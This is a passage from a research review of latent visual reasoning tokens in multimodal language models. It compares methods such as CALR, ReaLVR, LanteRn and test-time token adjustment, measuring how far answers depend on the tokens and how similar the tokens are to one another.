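With the same base model and number of latent tokens, accuracy on GSM8k-Aug rose from 37.8% for Render-of-Thought to 63.8%. Written reasoning scored 81.2%. On GSM-Hard, which has larger numbers, accuracy rose only from 14.1% to 16.8%. The added supervision seems to account for much of the gain. A version that generated all its tokens at once scored 39.7% without the second model's supervision or the hidden question, 46.8% with the supervision, and 52.2% with both. Generating the tokens in blocks raised accuracy to 63.8%.

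The replacement test gave opposite results for CALR and Render-of-Thought. On 300 problems, swapping in another problem's latent tokens lowered CALR's accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, although the model could still see the correct question. Only 1.3% of its answers stayed the same, compared with 98% in Render-of-Thought. Hiding the question while keeping the latent tokens lowered accuracy by just 2.4 points.

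The decoder can also read the tokens. Its text matched 74% of the intermediate steps in a problem's reference solution, but only 7% of the steps in another problem's solution. Because training rewarded CALR for tokens that this decoder could read, their being readable doesn't establish that the answer depends on the decoded steps. The tokens could record the final answer separately. Researchers could test this by changing one intermediate number in the tokens and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

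### Improving the tokens while the weights stay fixed

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, attribute models' failure to use their latent tokens to the usual combination of losses, which trains a model to match visual targets and predict answers at the same time. During this training, the model's latent tokens came to resemble the targets more closely, but its accuracy rose and fell without a trend. When they inserted latent tokens from successive stages of training into the original model, which had not had this training, that model's accuracy rose steadily. They conclude that the tokens had improved but that the trained model had learned to take its answers from the image.

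They also found that training raised the first latent token's score for the closing marker far above its scores for words related to the answer. Halving the weight of the prediction loss lowered the marker's score and improved accuracy. These results support the idea that training can push latent tokens towards preparing the end of the span, but they concern the first position and don't explain why later positions converge.

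Their remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts four latent tokens separately for each question, while the model is in use. The first five adjustments pull each token towards two image patches that receive much attention from the question and away from four that receive little. Every token gets different patches, which should keep the tokens from becoming alike. Another 15 adjustments try small random changes and favour those that increase

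$$R = \frac{1}{3}\big[\max(0, E_1 - E_2) + \max(0, E_2 - E_3) + \max(0, E_3 - E_4)\big],$$

where $E_k$ is the entropy of the ten most probable words when the language-model head reads the $k$-th token. If the four entropies are 2.0, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.0, then $R = (0.5 + 0 + 0.6)/3$, or about 0.37. The reward makes the readout more concentrated along the span without reference to the correct answer. A researcher therefore can't take a falling entropy in these tokens as evidence that the model is approaching a conclusion, since the procedure selects for it.

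Zhang and colleagues compared how interventions affect this method and LVR. The table gives the change in accuracy on MMVP and on Hull-Bench, in percentage points.

| Intervention | MMVP, adjusted tokens | MMVP, LVR | Hull-Bench, adjusted tokens | Hull-Bench, LVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens removed | −4.33 | +0.33 | −1.90 | +0.21 |
| Strong noise added | −5.67 | −0.34 | −3.47 | +0.53 |
| Another question's tokens | −7.00 | −0.34 | −5.26 | +0.42 |

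Because the model's weights are frozen, removing the adjusted tokens returns it to exactly its original accuracy, 68.67% on MMVP and 65.40% on Hull-Bench. The whole gain therefore depends on having the tokens in the input. Replacing them with another question's tokens lowers accuracy below that of the original model, so their content matters too. The effects are modest, with a gain on MMVP of 13 out of 300 questions, and each question takes about 0.8 seconds longer.

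### Which remedies changed similarity, and which changed dependence

| Experiment | Similarity between latent tokens | Dependence of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| LanteRn, region covered | Not reported | Raised, with true targets |
| LanteRn, rotating shapes | Still 0.98 across puzzles | Raised, with true targets |
| MVH | Lower across inputs | Little change |
| ReaLVR | Lower across edited images; not reported across positions | Raised, though the model can often manage without the span |
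| CVRR | Not reported | Built in |
| CALR | Not reported; separately readable blocks require some variety | Raised strongly |
| Tokens adjusted for each question | Not reported | Raised modestly |

Of these methods, only ReaLVR has evidence of both lower token similarity and greater dependence on the tokens. MVH produces varied tokens, but its answers hardly depend on them, while the puzzle-trained LanteRn depends on tokens that hardly vary. Lowering similarity is therefore not enough to stop a model from bypassing its tokens, and preventing bypass does not ensure that the tokens are informative.

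None of the experiments measured saturation before and after a successful remedy. CALR would be a good first model to test, because its tokens have been shown to affect the answer and can be decoded. If its later tokens still had cosines close to 1, that would show that high similarity is compatible with useful reasoning.

### Latent tokens as a training aid

An opposing view is that latent tokens matter mainly during training. Learning to predict visual targets might improve the weights a model uses to read images, and the improvement would remain even if the model later ignored its latent tokens. Kshirsagar reached this conclusion about the chess model, and *Cosine Misleads* argues similarly about five versions of LVR. A developer who accepted this view could omit the latent tokens at inference and avoid the extra steps.

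Training with latent targets supports this view only if it beats training on the same data without them. Viveiros and colleagues found no such advantage on ordinary images, where LanteRn and the dummy-token model both scored 79%. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* provides a looser comparison by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Visual-CoT without any latent reasoning.

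| Benchmark | Ordinary fine-tuning | LVR |
|---|---|---|
| V\* | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| MMVP | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| BLINK | 53.0% | 51.8% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 44.7% | 51.3% |

LVR has a clear advantage only on the last benchmark. Its training also used Visual-CoT but followed a different recipe, so even that advantage may not come from the latent targets. A fairer test would train one model with latent targets, one with dummy tokens and one with neither, then run all three without a span.

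This view doesn't explain every model. Zhang and colleagues never changed the weights, so their gain can't come from training, and CALR's answers get much worse when it receives the wrong latent tokens. ReaLVR lies in between. It beats LVR by 3.3 points and loses 3.0 when its span is removed, but the two figures come from different sets of questions, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain remains in the weights.

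### Describing the picture in words

Li and colleagues responded to bypass by replacing latent tokens with written descriptions. Their model, CapImagine, answers about six more V\* questions correctly than Monet, and its answers do follow the descriptions.

Written descriptions are also easier for a model to produce than latent tokens. A language model can already write a plausible description, whereas a latent token has to land at the right point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A person can also read the description and check it against the image. However, some visual content, such as the exact outline of an irregular shape, takes many words to describe, and the description may still be imprecise. Xiao and colleagues did not compare ReaLVR with CapImagine, so it remains unclear whether the better-trained latent tokens now work as well as written descriptions.
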